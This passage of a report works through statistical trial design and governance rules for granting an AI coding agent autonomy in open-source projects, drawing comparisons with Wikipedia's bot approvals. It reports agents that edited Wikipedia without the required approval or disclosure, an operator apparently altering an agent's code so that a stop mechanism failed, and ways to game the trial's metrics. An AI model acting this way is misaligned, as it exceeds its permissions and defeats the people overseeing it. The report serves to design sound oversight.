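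Suppose first that the 600 newcomers in each group are unrelated people, 20% of whom return. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the difference between the groups, is:

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 600 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 600) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.5 points, each way. If the groups had identical retention, the interval would run from −4.5 to +4.5 points, and the permission would narrowly pass if the margin were set at 5 points.

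However, some projects keep more of their newcomers than others. The within-project correlation is the share of all the variation in who returns that lies between projects. At 0, knowing someone's project is no help in predicting whether they return, and at 1, everyone in a project does the same thing. The correlation multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by a factor called the design effect:

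1 + (newcomers per project − 1) × correlation = 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95

The standard error rises to 3.2 points, as if the trial had about 615 unrelated people instead of 1,200. Even if the observed difference is zero, the confidence interval now runs from −6.3 to +6.3 points, so the agent does not get the permission. A looser rule would use a one-sided 95% bound, which lies 1.645 standard errors below the estimate. This would double the risk of passing an agent whose harm equals the margin, from 2.5% to 5%. With an observed difference of zero, the bound would be a loss of 5.3 points, so the agent still would not get the permission.

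A trial's power is the chance that a harmless agent passes. Here it is 34% under the foundation's rule and 46% under the looser one. Researchers often aim for 80%, which requires a margin of at least 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the interval and 0.84 for the power). The foundation would need 98 projects per group, or 78 under the looser rule. This table gives the number per group under the foundation's own rule, with 20 newcomers per project:

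| Within-project correlation | 3-point margin | 5-point margin | 8-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 51 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 167 | 60 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 273 | 98 | 39 |
| 0.10 | 405 | 146 | 57 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of projects needed. With 30 projects per group and a correlation of 0.05, the foundation could reliably rule out only losses of 9 points or more. A 9-point loss is almost half of the newcomers who would have stayed.

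Adding projects helps more than running the trial for longer. Doubling the number of projects cuts the standard error from 3.2 points to 2.3, while doubling the newcomers per project cuts it only to 2.8. Even with unlimited newcomers in each project, the foundation would need 51 projects per group.

### Are these inputs realistic?

A retention rate of 20% is plausible, though published rates vary widely with how retention is defined. Assavakamhaenghan, Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues (2021), in *Does the First-Response Matter for Future Contributions?*, cite a finding that fewer than 18% of newcomers to Hadoop kept contributing. *A Simple NLP-based Approach to Support Onboarding and Retention* (2018) cites a study of mailing lists in which about one newcomer in 17 stayed. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* reports a much higher rate: about 45% of 569 early contributors to LangChain, a framework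 for building AI applications, returned within a year. At that rate, a 5-point margin would require 152 projects per group, because chance variation is greatest when a rate is near 50%.

Within-project correlations for retention are harder to find. A correlation of 0.05 implies that projects' true retention rates have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of projects would fall between 11% and 29%. The five rates in the text of *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* run from under 35% to 69%, which implies a correlation of around 0.09. That is probably too high for the foundation's projects, because the five were picked out as extreme cases and two of them had many Microsoft staff.

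*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports correlations for people's pull requests in 280 repositories: 0.17 for time to resolution, 0.31 for review rounds and 0.48 for comments. The correlation for rejection, a yes-or-no outcome like retention, was 0.13, but on a statistical scale that makes it look larger. It corresponds to about 0.07 for an outcome with a 20% rate. If retention varied between projects as much as rejection does, the foundation would need about 117 projects per group. The guess of 0.05 is therefore reasonable but slightly optimistic, and the foundation should estimate the correlation from its own projects' past records before the trial.

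Twenty newcomers per project may also be optimistic. Hoshikawa and colleagues found only 1,117 pull requests from newcomers for beginner issues in 37 popular projects over four years, or about eight per project per year. Other newcomers arrive without going through those issues, but a small project may still not attract 20 in six months.

The simple design effect also assumes that every project attracts the same number of newcomers. Assavakamhaenghan and colleagues found between 179 and 2,024 first contributions in each of the 20 projects with the most contributors in npm, the JavaScript package registry. If the standard deviation of the number of newcomers per project were as large as the average, and the analysis weighted every newcomer equally, the foundation would need 149 projects per group instead of 98. Projects that share maintainers enter the trial as a single unit, which further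 raises the number of projects needed.

### Testing three outcomes together

All of these figures are for retention alone. The foundation also tests reviewer load and tone, and the effect on its error rates depends on how it combines the results. The table assumes that the three results are independent, that each test has 80% power, and that each has a 2.5% risk of error:

| Decision rule | Error that becomes more likely | Chance with one outcome | Chance with three |
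|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only if all three pass | Rejecting a harmless agent | 20% | 49% |
| Approve if any one passes | Approving an agent whose harm equals the margin on every outcome | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Stop if any one shows significant harm | Stopping a harmless agent | 2.5% | 7.3% |

Requiring an agent to pass all three tests doesn't call for a stricter threshold, since an agent that drives off newcomers must still pass the retention test. It does require more data. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that dividing the permitted risk of a wrong rejection among the tests is enough to preserve overall power, even if the outcomes are correlated. For an overall power of 80%, each test would need 93.3% power, which raises the number of projects needed to test retention from 98 to 150 per group. The foundation could reduce this number by giving retention a larger share of the permitted risk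 if it can measure load and tone more precisely.

Under an "any one passes" rule, dividing the 2.5% by three would bring the false approval rate back down. But this correction only protects against an agent that does unacceptable harm on every outcome. An agent that drove newcomers away while everyone stayed polite could still be approved on tone, so the rule is unsuitable for guardrails at any threshold.

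### What a single project can learn

The maintainers of a single project can detect a large change in reviewer load within weeks. Suppose they spend an average of 20 hours a week on review, with a weekly standard deviation of 5 hours. By comparing the eight weeks before a new permission with the eight weeks after it, they can estimate the change to within about 5 hours, which is precise enough to clearly show a rise to 30 hours but not a rise to 22. Busy spells that last several weeks would make the estimate less precise, and the maintainers would still have to check whether something else, such as a major release, had caused the extra work.

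The same project can learn almost nothing about retention within a year. Only people who arrive in the first half of the year will have complete six-month records by year's end. With 20 newcomers before the change and 20 after, the standard error of the difference in retention is about 13 percentage points. If four of the first 20 returned and none of the second 20 did, the difference would not be statistically significant (p = 0.11). A very large project would get a less noisy estimate, but it would still have no comparison group.

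### Getting more from existing records and more projects

The easiest improvement is to adjust the results for each project's retention rate before the trial. If projects' true rates in the earlier period and the trial have a correlation of 0.8, and the foundation has records of 100 earlier newcomers per project, the adjustment would cut the number of projects needed to measure retention alone from 98 per group to about 71. The main work is applying the same definitions to old data. The adjustment helps less if agents have recently changed who contributes.

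The foundation could also pool its trial with others. Three foundations of the same size would have 90 projects per group, which would be enough with the adjustment. They would have to use the same agent, permissions and definitions, and agree on a margin. But the pooled average may describe few of the projects. An agent that lowered results by 12 points in a quarter of the projects and had no effect on the rest would have an average effect of −3 points, and it would pass a large enough trial.

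### Early indicators as substitutes

Evaluators may want to replace six-month retention with a measure available within days, such as whether a newcomer gets a first reply from a person. For the substitute to give the right answer, newcomers who get a reply must stay more often, and the agent's whole effect on retention must pass through that reply. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) calls this second condition the surrogacy assumption. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes a version of it as untestable in practice.

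The best evidence on first replies comes from Wikipedia. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (Zhou, Chen and Budak, 2026) covers 34,073 newcomers who had asked an assigned volunteer mentor a question. About a quarter never got a reply. Those who did were 4.6 percentage points more likely to edit an article in the next 14 days. After adjustment for 164 characteristics recorded before the reply, the gap shrank to 1.8 points (95% interval 0.6 to 3.0). When the 14 days were counted from the question for everyone, the gap was 0.9 points and no longer significant. Of eight comparisons later in the first year, only one was significant after correction, a 1.5-point increase in the share who edited at least once in the second half-year.

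A human reply probably helps a little, but counting replies is a poor substitute for measuring retention. Suppose the new permission cut the share of newcomers who hear from a person by 20 points. If the 1.8-point effect carried over to open source and lasted, retention would fall by less than 0.4 points. The agent could do far more harm by taking beginner tasks, without changing the reply rate. Zhou and colleagues also compared a reply with silence, whereas many newcomers in the trial would get a reply from the agent.

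The evidence from open source is even weaker. In the completed version of *Does the First-Response Matter for Future Contributions?*, Assavakamhaenghan analysed 2.77 million first pull requests. Interaction with other contributors was associated with future contributions, but characteristics of the project, the person and the work also had a large effect. *On the impact of pull request decisions on future contributions* (2018) found that fewer people submit another pull request after a rejection than after an acceptance, which may partly reflect who gets rejected.

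An indicator that predicts retention well can still mislead evaluators, because raising the indicator may not raise retention. On the 27 Wikipedias that tested the newcomer homepage, Warncke-Wang and colleagues found that first-day activity was strongly associated with staying. The homepage led more newcomers to make a first edit but did not improve retention, probably because keen newcomers tend both to edit early and to stay, and a prompt to edit does not make other newcomers keener.

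The most promising substitute is the same outcome measured sooner. In *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, return rates changed little after 90 days, so a 90-day return rate might stand in for the six-month one. This fits the experience of online platforms. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, who agreed that the short-term version of an outcome is often hard to improve on as a substitute. They also agreed that effects rarely change direction over time, but that effects on retention are especially likely to change in size. This is a serious limitation here because a non-inferiority test depends on the size of the effect.

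Even a good early indicator shortens the wait for results more than it reduces the amount of data needed. In a one-year trial, a 90-day outcome would let the foundation include nine months of newcomers instead of six, which would cut the standard error only from 3.2 points to about 3.0. Early indicators also lead to some wrong decisions. At Netflix, 79% of the changes that a prediction from early data would have approved also passed when judged on two months of results, so about one approval in five would have been premature.

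### Checking results before the end

The foundation will want to stop the trial quickly if the agent does serious harm, but repeated checks add chances for error. Suppose it checks five times, evenly spaced, and approves the permission the first time the 95% interval rules out harm as large as the margin. An agent whose true harm equals the margin would pass about 7% of the time, instead of 2.5% with a single check.

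Sequential designs correct for this with stricter thresholds. The O'Brien–Fleming method, for example, requires the estimate to be 4.56 standard errors above the margin at the first of five checks and 2.04 at the last. To have the option to stop early, the foundation would need about three more projects per group.

A trial is safer if it checks repeatedly for harm but tests for approval only once. Schultzberg and colleagues used this design in their simulations, with ten checks for deterioration during the trial and a single non-inferiority test at the end. Stopping for harm cannot make a false approval more likely, though it can occasionally end the trial of a harmless agent. The design would suit the foundation's measures of reviewer load and tone much better than retention, because if newcomers join over six months, the first six-month retention result arrives just as the last newcomer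 joins.

### Prior evidence and exit interviews

Bayesian updating combines the trial result with what evaluators already believed about the agent, expressed as a range of plausible effects called a prior. Suppose the observed difference is zero. If the evaluators started with no view, there is about a 6% chance that the true loss exceeds 5 points. If they believed the effect was probably within 3 points of zero (a standard deviation of 3), that chance is about 1%. If they expected a 3-point loss, with the same uncertainty, it is about 6%.

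In a Bayesian analysis, the choice of prior could decide whether the agent gets the permission, even without data from more newcomers. Results from earlier trials of the same agent in similar projects are a sound basis for the prior, but the developer's confidence is not. The panel should choose the prior before the trial and also publish the result under a more pessimistic one. Repeated checks are still a problem with Bayesian methods, because stopping at the first favourable result makes it easier for a harmful agent to pass.

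Exit interviews can reveal a cause of harm long before the trial's statistics do. If the agent played a part in one departure in ten, and the people leaving recognised it, 30 randomly chosen interviews would have a 96% chance of including at least one such departure. Several people describing the same problem would be a good reason to change the agent immediately. However, someone who found no beginner tasks may not know that an agent had taken them all.

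A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence. If none of the 30 blamed the agent, it could still have caused up to about 10% of departures. With 480 of the 600 newcomers leaving, that is around 45 people, which is more than the foundation's margin of 30.

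## Deciding how much autonomy the evidence supports

With 30 projects in each group, even a harmless agent has only about a one-in-three chance of passing the foundation's retention test. The foundation should therefore expect an unclear result and decide before the trial how it will respond to one. Otherwise, maintainers will interpret an unclear result as safe or harmful depending on whether they like the agent.

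### A rule for each result

The foundation should publish its plan in a dated document that nobody can change unnoticed. The plan should give the definitions, the margins, the date of the analysis and the decision that follows from each result. Otherwise, an analyst with three cut-offs for inactivity, two ways of excluding suspected agents and two starting dates for the six months could compute retention in 12 ways, and one of them might well pass by luck.

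Each outcome can then have one of three results. For retention, with a margin of 5 percentage points, they are:

| Result | 95% interval for the change | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Entirely above −5 | −4 to +2 | Retention is no obstacle to the permission |
| Inconclusive | Reaches −5 or lower and includes zero | −8 to +6 | Keep the approval step and collect more data |
| Fail | Reaches −5 or lower and lies entirely below zero | −9 to −1 | Withdraw the permission and look for the cause |

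An interval from −9 to −1 is reason enough to stop, because it shows some harm and that harm may exceed the margin.

The foundation grants the permission if retention, reviewer load and tone all pass, and withdraws it if any of them fails. For any other result, it keeps the approval step unless the plan describes a narrower permission to try next.

A pass applies only to the permissions tested in the trial. An agent that passes a trial of opening pull requests and replying to newcomers may do both in all 60 projects, but it needs another trial before it can review or merge. The foundation should also keep the approval step in a few randomly chosen projects, because some harms, such as code that gradually becomes harder to learn, take longer than a trial to appear.

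### Withdrawing a permission

Pausing an agent for a week delays some repairs, while leaving a harmful one running can cost a project people who won't come back. Withdrawal should therefore require less evidence than approval. Any maintainer should be able to pause the agent in their project, and only the panel that set the margins should be able to restore it. The plan could list these triggers:

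- **The same day:** the agent attacks someone, conceals that it is an agent or acts outside its permission, or its log has a gap.
- **After two bad weeks:** newcomers wait twice as long as before for a reply from a person, or a reviewer spends more extra time than the project agreed to.
- **After a year:** the permission expires unless the panel renews it.

Newcomer retention is a poor trigger for pausing an agent in a single project. If 20% of newcomers normally return, there is an 11% chance that none of the next ten will. A rule that paused the agent whenever this happened would pause a harmless agent in about three of 30 projects.

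A named person should be accountable for the agent, with a deputy to cover holidays. This person needs the authority to switch the agent off, and should reply to complaints personally and repair any damage. In the Matplotlib case, the operator was anonymous and Shambaugh had nobody to complain to. Among the 281 AI policies that Hora and colleagues classified, 43.4% make human contributors accountable for their contributions, and none states that accountability is unnecessary. But a contributor who is accountable for one pull request may never see what the agent does to a project over six months, so the foundation needs someone who is accountable for the agent as a whole.

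### Wikipedia's bot approvals

Bots have edited Wikipedia since 2002, and its approval process is the oldest working model for decisions of this kind. Wikipedia's bot policy, in its May 2024 version, sets out the steps:

1. **Request.** The operator describes exactly what the bot will do, how fast, and whether a person will supervise it. The operator must show that the task is harmless and useful and that the community wants it.
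2. **Review.** Members of the Bot Approvals Group, experienced volunteers whom the community has approved for the job, discuss the request in public with anyone else who is interested.
3. **Trial.** A member of the group usually approves a short trial. The operator checks the bot's edits and repairs its mistakes.
4. **Decision.** The group approves or declines the task. A completely new task usually needs a new request.
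5. **Revocation.** Anyone can ask for a re-examination, which may end the approval or add conditions. Administrators can block a bot that breaks its terms.

Several of these rules would suit an agent in an open-source project. Each bot has its own account, which identifies its operator. Many bots have a stop button that other people can use. Operators are not allowed to use the bot's account to answer messages about the bot, so someone with a complaint gets a reply from a person.

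The process mainly checks the task and the edits. Its social requirements, such as informative messages and a civil, prompt operator, cover only how the bot and its operator behave. The policy does not require anyone to count how many newcomers stay, or to compare pages with and without the bot. A bot that correctly undid bad edits could pass even if its messages drove honest beginners away. Halfaker and colleagues think something similar happened with Wikipedia's quality-control tools.

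In March 2008, on Wikipedia's bot approvals talk page (*Bots/Requests for approval/Archive 5*), an editor called Martinp23 argued that a trial of 50 edits or two days measured only a bot's technical merits. He said too few people came across the bot in that time to object, so complaints arrived after approval. He proposed a further month of probation, during which the summary of every edit would link to the discussion. Another editor suggested that approvals expire after six months.

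The bot operator Misza13 replied that the proposal would add bureaucracy to a process that many already found too heavy. He wrote that he would rather run his bots and pretend the group didn't exist than deal with more of it. This is a serious objection to any approval process, because honest operators do most of the paperwork and the others can ignore it.

A draft revision of Wikipedia's bot policy, discussed on the policy's talk page (*Bot policy/Archive 22*), included a trial of about a month for bots whose function was not yet widely accepted. The 2024 policy sets no fixed length but allows extended trials, and *Bots/Requests for approval/CopyPatrolBot* (2024) records a 30-day trial. A month gives people time to complain, but it is far too short to show whether newcomers stay.

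### Wikipedia's 2026 restriction on AI text

An approval process also depends on operators applying for approval. In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing articles on English Wikipedia. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers recognised the text as AI-generated, and the account then disclosed that it was an agent built with Anthropic's Claude and running on OpenClaw. Editors blocked it. A post on the agent's blog, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*, acknowledged that it "hadn't filed for approval" and called the block fair.

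One editor had silenced the agent with a string of characters meant to trigger Claude's safety features. The string failed the second time, and the editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts. A stop mechanism is only reliable if the operator cannot disable it, so in the foundation's trial, maintainers should be able to revoke the agent's access to the project, whatever its software does.

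On 20 March, English Wikipedia's editors prohibited using large language models to generate or rewrite article content, because the results often violate Wikipedia's content policies, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The earlier guideline had covered only new articles written from scratch, as Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* explains. Editors may still use a model for translation, and to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own.

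The new rule restricts text rather than automation, so a bot that follows fixed rules can still apply for approval. Editors based the rule on the quality of AI text and the work of dealing with it, without measurements of how AI text affected newcomers. Acting without them was reasonable when AI-related problems were already overwhelming editors. But the rule does not address operators who never apply. In October, Greig (2026) reported in *Wikimedia Foundation* the foundation's finding that OpenAI's agents had tried to edit Wikipedia without the disclosure and approval required of bots.

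### What open-source projects do instead

Most open-source projects have no equivalent of the Bot Approvals Group. They write rules for contributors and enforce them one pull request at a time. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted to AI policy and found that maintainers had created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half.

The 281 policies included 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions. Closing pull requests with little or no review made up 48.4% of these, banning or blocking users 20.8%, and prohibiting fully autonomous agents 13.8%. Others included labelling suspicious pull requests and publicly denouncing offenders. None of the ten types of measure involves testing an agent's effect on the community before letting it in.

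Written rules also have limited reach. In *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, a discussion about OpenStreetMap's website, Norman (2026) noted that people who put in little effort are unlikely to read a policy. He had hoped that being stricter with pull requests that fail automatic tests would help, but when he checked the data, most of the AI pull requests had passed.

GitHub has therefore given maintainers controls that don't depend on contributors reading anything. In February 2026, it let projects disable pull requests or restrict them to collaborators, and in June it added a limit on how many pull requests each outsider can have open at once, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026). GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards the limit,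 drafts do not, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. At the end of June, GitHub also let projects restrict who can open issues, according to its *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026). If a project restricts both pull requests and issues to collaborators, newcomers have no ordinary way to report a bug or offer a fix.

Some projects have replaced outside code with their own agents' work. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes how Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or discussion. Flue's creator, Fred Schott, says he is still looking for the right way to bring people in from those discussions. tldraw also refuses outside pull requests. Maintainers in such projects no longer have to review strangers' code, and outsiders can still suggest ideas. But beginners lose the chance to write a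 change, have someone criticise it and see it merged, which is how many maintainers started.

### Who pays for filters

A limit on open pull requests mostly affects people who submit in bulk. A beginner with one pull request never reaches a limit of three, and may get a faster review because the queue is shorter. Filters based on a contributor's history can affect beginners more, because they have no history with the project. GitHub plans to let projects automatically exempt people from the limit if they have already had a pull request merged there, have an older account or belong to a particular organisation. These exemptions would do beginners little harm if everyone else could still open a few pull requests, but the same criteria would do much more harm if people had to meet them to open any at all.

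Account age is an especially weak sign that someone is human, because an agent can work through its operator's ten-year-old account and a student may have joined GitHub last week. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* reports that about 36 million developers joined in 2025 and credits AI with helping new developers make their first contributions sooner. Many honest beginners will therefore have both a new account and some help from AI.

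Suppose 100 newcomers each open a pull request on a project, and 60 are agents and 40 are people. The project blocks accounts less than three months old, which excludes half of the agents and 30% of the people. This turns away 12 people, yet agents still open 30 of the remaining 58 pull requests, or 52%.

These percentages are invented, and Hora and colleagues say it is still unclear how such restrictions affect legitimate contributors. But filters by account age or history very probably shift some of the burden of agents onto human newcomers. A fairer test requires something a real beginner can easily provide. The project behind Vitest, a software testing tool, labels suspicious pull requests "maybe automated" and closes them after three days unless a real person responds. A human newcomer needs to write only a sentence or two, although an agent could fake such a response.

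### The foundation's scorecard

Suppose the foundation's trial is over. In the group that kept the approval step, 120 of 600 newcomers contributed again within six months. In the group with the new permission, 112 of 590 did. The other results, also invented, come from maintainers' diaries, human checks of replies to newcomers, and project records:

| Outcome | With approval | Without approval | Change and 95% interval | Requirement | Result |
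|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed per project per month | 14 | 17 | +3 (+1 to +5) | An increase | Pass |
| Review hours per project per week | 20.0 | 20.5 | +0.5 (−0.7 to +1.7) | Rule out a rise of 2 hours | Pass |
| Newcomers who got a hostile or dismissive reply from a person | 3.0% | 3.1% | +0.1 points (−2.1 to +2.2) | Rule out a rise of 3 points | Pass |
| Newcomers who returned within six months | 20% | 19% | −1 point (−7.3 to +5.3) | Rule out a fall of 5 points | Inconclusive |

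Reviewer load is within its margin. Tone looks unchanged, but the trial has not ruled out a 2-point rise in the share of newcomers who get a bad reply, which would be an increase of two-thirds. People who find that unacceptable should ask for a smaller margin next time.

The best estimate is a small loss in retention, but the true loss could be as high as 7 points, or about 43 of the 590 newcomers. The foundation therefore cannot grant the full permission. But it has no evidence of harm serious enough to justify abandoning the agent, and the agent is clearly fixing more bugs.

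A partial permission makes sense here if the foundation included it in its plan. The agent could open pull requests without approval but would have to leave beginner issues and first replies to people. These limits would remove two of the most direct ways it could drive newcomers away, and they would add little work. If a project had 20 newcomers in six months and each first reply took ten minutes, the replies would take a little over three hours in total. Some easy bugs would stay unfixed for longer, as they already do when maintainers save them for beginners.

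The agent could still harm newcomers by filling the review queue or duplicating their work. The foundation should therefore allow it only a few open pull requests per project, have reviewers review people's pull requests before the agent's, and bar it from issues that someone has already claimed.

An inconclusive result was arguably supposed to keep the approval step in place, so the partial permission should begin as a second trial in randomly chosen projects, while the others keep requiring approval for every pull request. People should handle beginner issues and first replies in both groups, so that the groups differ only in whether the agent's pull requests need approval.

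The foundation should draw half of each new group from each of the two old groups, in case the first trial has lasting effects. It also needs more projects, about 71 per group if it adjusts for earlier retention, so it would have to find partners. If it cannot find them, it should say openly that the partial permission rests mainly on a judgement about how agents harm newcomers, and let the permission expire after a year.

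### Objections to waiting for social evidence

Recruiting newcomers for six months and following each of them for another six takes a year, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model. Some of the evidence will still apply. If an agent drives people away by taking all the beginner tasks, a more capable model with the same permission may take them even faster. Evidence about the agent's replies becomes outdated much sooner, because a new model may write quite differently. After an update, the foundation could check load and tone again for a few weeks and keep measuring retention using the projects that still have the approval step. If the new model behaves very differently, the foundation should go back to requiring approval.

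**Agents that each pass a test alone can still do harm together.** Five agents that each lower retention by 1 point could all pass a 5-point test, yet together they could reduce retention from 20% to 15%. In a review queue, delays can grow faster than the number of agents. In the earlier example, reviewers could handle 50 pull requests a week, and 40 arrived. One agent that adds three a week raises the average time to a decision from 0.7 days to one day, but three such agents raise it to a week.

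A community should therefore set one margin for all its agents together and measure it against projects with as little agent activity as possible. It should also limit the total number of pull requests the agents can open. Neither step stops an operator who spreads pull requests across hundreds of projects. GitHub acknowledges that its per-project limit does not prevent this and is exploring controls that work across projects.

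The best argument against a slow process is that projects need help now. By late June 2026, Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests, according to MacManus. Four weeks after introducing a team of agents, Vercel said they were writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests it merged and closing 70% to 80% of issues. For five years, issues at Astro, a framework for building websites, had arrived faster than maintainers could handle them, until agents took over the sorting. Neither account covers what happened to newcomers, but people whose bug reports go unanswered for years may also leave.

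Yet a project can have much of this benefit and still require approval. In the systems MacManus describes, a person typically makes the final decision to merge. If an agent opens 40 pull requests a month and each takes three minutes to approve, approving them for a year while waiting for evidence takes 24 hours of work. That may be too much for a lone maintainer who is about to give up. Such a project has few newcomers to lose and could reasonably accept a wider margin, provided the maintainer states this before seeing any results.

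**Developers will game the measures.** Once developers know that retention counts, they could have the agent prompt every newcomer to fix a spelling mistake on day 170. Maintainers who want to keep the agent could be unusually kind to beginners during the trial. The foundation can publish its measures but choose at random, and without warning, which newcomers to interview and which contributions to check by hand. It can also measure retention again after a year, when a single prompted correction will matter less. The developer should not collect the data or decide which contributions count. But the community would welcome some attempts to improve the score, such as having the agent leave easy issues alone to raise retention.

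**Some communities will refuse agents regardless of the measured results.** They are entitled to do so, even if a trial succeeds elsewhere. Their reasons differ. Wikipedia's cofounder Jimmy Wales said in June 2026 that it would not let AI edit directly because "you can't really trust it enough" (AFP, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*). Better evidence of accuracy could in principle resolve that concern, and Wales thought agents might already be useful for alerting editors to news they would otherwise miss. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) gives protecting a "purely human-written corpus" as another reason for Wikipedia's restriction. No retention figure could resolve that objection, because the people who hold it value human authorship itself.

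Fifteen of the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues examined prohibit AI for every kind of contribution. At least one other project, NetBox, has replaced its ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for agents. A community that refuses an agent should say whether any evidence would change its mind, so that nobody asks its volunteers to spend a year on a trial that cannot affect the decision. The foundation should not make a project's funding depend on accepting the agent.
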